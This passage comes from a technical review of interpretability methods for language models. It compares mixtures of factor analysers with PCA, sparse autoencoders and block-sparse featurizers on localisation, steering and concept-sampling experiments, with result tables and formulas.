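Steering moves an activation towards a centre rather than adding the centre to it, because a centre is a location and adding it would count the mean of all text twice. Loadings can be added directly because they are differences between activations in the same region. In a test on Gemma's layer 18, adding centres instead of moving towards them cut the average steering score from 0.24 to 0.12.

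In one of Llama's regions, moving towards the centre promoted words for genres, such as *thriller*, *horror*, *sitcom* and *romance*. One loading promoted *fantasy*, *RPG* and *realms*, another *sitcom* and *television*, and a third *detective* and *spy*. In a narrow region for the word *National*, the loadings separated historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. These are selected examples, and an individual loading need not have a clear meaning because the loadings can be rotated.

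### Eight localisation tasks

Shafran and colleagues also tested MFA on patching tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Of the four tasks for each model, three concern facts about cities and one concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question about colours. The "masking" method in the table selects from the raw coordinates.

| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | Masking | Learned rotation |
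|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | **85.7** | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | **69.7** |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | **67.7** |
| Gemma: position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | **92.0** |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | **81.6** | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | **69.1** |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | **64.1** |
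| Llama: position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | **91.7** |

MFA beat the sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks. It beat masking on five tasks and the learned rotation on two. It also beat PCA on every task except position in Llama, though its lead over PCA on position in Gemma is uncertain because the benchmark's published PCA score on that task is 81.

Some of MFA's advantage comes from the set-up. The autoencoders were trained on general text, but Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the large general-text mixtures. They also tried several ranks and numbers of regions and reported the best result on the validation data, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. As with the other methods, a mask trained with labels selected which parts to patch.

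Performance also varied between layers. On the continent task in Gemma, MFA fell to 56.0 at layer 8, where the autoencoder scored 66.7 and masking 69.0.

Two further experiments help to explain the results. In the first, run on Gemma, the mask could select only centres. The scores for city facts hardly changed, but the score for position fell from 80 to 39. In the second, a single factor analysis model of the same rank replaced the mixture. It matched MFA on the city facts but scored only 35.0 on position in Gemma and 34.8 in Llama.

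The result on city facts is the clearest case so far of factor analysis outperforming PCA. If a single factor analyser matched MFA, it beat PCA by 7 to 16 points. The noise model may not explain the gap, because the PCA scores came from the benchmark's published results and the two methods may have differed in rank and fitting. The same result also means that these tasks did not require a mixture.

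Shafran and colleagues conclude from the position task that complex variables need local subspaces. However, both models had the same rank, which gave the mixture many more directions in total. A mixture with 100 regions of rank 25 has 2,500 directions, compared with 25 for the single model. PCA, which also uses one subspace for all activations but wasn't limited to that rank, scored 74.3 in Llama, above MFA's 70.5. Testing a single factor analysis with a much higher rank would show whether the single model scored poorly because it had no separate regions or because it had too few directions.

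### Steering against sparse autoencoders

For the main steering test, Shafran and colleagues used the large mixtures again. At each layer, they steered with 250 randomly chosen centres or autoencoder features and had the model continue "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and for how well it matched a description of the centre or feature. The researchers tried about 15 steering strengths and kept the best result for each centre or feature.

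In Gemma, moving activations towards centres gave roughly double the median score of autoencoder features. In Llama, the median was about a third higher, except at layer 8. MFA also beat difference in means in most settings. Prompting and the supervised method ReFT-r1 beat both MFA and the autoencoders. Using more regions did not consistently improve results.

MFA scored higher on the concept rating but somewhat lower on fluency. At Gemma's later layer, its average fluency was 0.85 to 0.90 out of 2, compared with 1.00 for the autoencoders.

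The methods were not all tested on the same concepts. Each centre had a description based on its most typical passages, while each autoencoder feature had its own published description. The centres may have been easier to express if they represented broader themes. The size of MFA's advantage also depends on the choice of summary statistic. On a separate sample of 100 from Gemma's layer 18, the *mean* score was 0.24 for MFA, about a quarter higher than the autoencoders' 0.195.

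### One region for a whole concept

A researcher who wants to study ANIMALS has to find the right region among thousands. Appapogu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the one most closely associated with each concept and then sampled from it. On average, this did worse than a single factor analysis in three of their four models. The scores for DAYS varied most:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
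|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, one region | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Single factor analysis | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |

These results are consistent with the favourable ones. The steering test by Shafran and colleagues only required a region to express whatever it already represented, whereas this test required it to cover a concept that someone else had chosen. If Monday and Friday belong to different regions, no single region will produce all seven days. The activations also come from just before the day's name, and in general text they may look much the same there whether a day, a date or a place follows.

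A general mixture can still cover more of a concept than a short list of examples does. In Gemma-3-1B, the region chosen for COUNTRIES produced 65 mentions of countries that were not in the training examples, compared with 26 for a single factor analysis.

A fairer test of MFA would use several regions. We could compute the responsibilities for all the animal sentences and average them:

w_j = (1/n) Σ_i R_j(x_i)

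We would then keep enough regions to account for, say, 90% of the total, choose one at random with probability proportional to w_j, and sample from it. This method needs animal sentences but no labels for individual animals. If it scored much higher than using a single region, the selection rule, not the mixture itself, would be responsible for the low scores.

Shafran and colleagues set the number of regions by hand and gave them all the same rank, although a region for one word and a region for all films are unlikely to have the same dimension. Held-out likelihood could guide both choices, but this would require training many more mixtures. Shafran and colleagues also warn that the mixture assigns an activation to some region even if the activation is unlike anything in the training text and fits no region well.

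### Adding subspaces together

A mixture assumes that each activation comes from one region, but a sentence can be about an animal, an emotion and a day at once. If each of these has ten values and they combine freely, a mixture needs 1,000 regions to give every combination its own centre. If the language model adds the three representations together, three subspaces are enough to represent every combination.

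Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose modelling activations as such a sum, with each active concept contributing one point from its own curved surface, or *manifold*. They then ask whether sparse autoencoders, which also add up directions, recover these surfaces in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

An autoencoder can represent a circle by *capture*, in which a small group of features spans the circle's plane and is active for every point on it, or by *tiling*, in which different features respond to different parts of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens and found a mixture of the two. Describing a concept well took many more features than the space it occupied had dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to a particular last digit and others to a decade. Tiling is similar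 to a concept spreading over several MFA regions, because in both cases someone has to work out which pieces belong together.

*Block-sparse featurizers* try to avoid this by learning small groups of directions, called blocks, that switch on and off together. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write an activation as

x = Σ_(g in S) D_g z_g + e

where S is the set of active blocks, the columns of D_g span the subspace of block g and z_g gives the position within it. The blocks should satisfy

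minimise ½ ‖x − Σ_g D_g z_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty λ applies to each active block and is higher for blocks that are rarely active. It does not increase when an active block uses more of its dimensions. In practice, a simple version keeps the few blocks with the longest vectors z_g. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that a whole colour circle can then switch on as one unit, which should in theory reduce tiling.

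To test this, Fel and colleagues generated artificial data by adding circles, spheres and other shapes together. Their three block-sparse methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the individual shapes, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. MFA broke up the shapes or collapsed them. Because the data were built from the kind of sum that block-sparse methods assume and MFA does not, the test confirms the argument about combinations but doesn't show which assumption suits language models. Their experiments on real networks used image models, where the blocks they found typically had two to four dimensions.

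Block subspaces pass through the origin, whereas an MFA region has a centre. A linear subspace with one extra dimension can still contain any affine subspace, but a block does not specify where along that extra dimension the concept's activations lie. To sample from a block as Appapogu and colleagues do, we would have to estimate the centre separately, for example by averaging z_g over sentences about animals.

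*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses the problem of choosing each block's rank in advance by adding a penalty on the singular values of the block's map from input to output. The penalty can push unneeded singular values towards zero, so a block that starts with room for ten dimensions can end up using only two for a circle.
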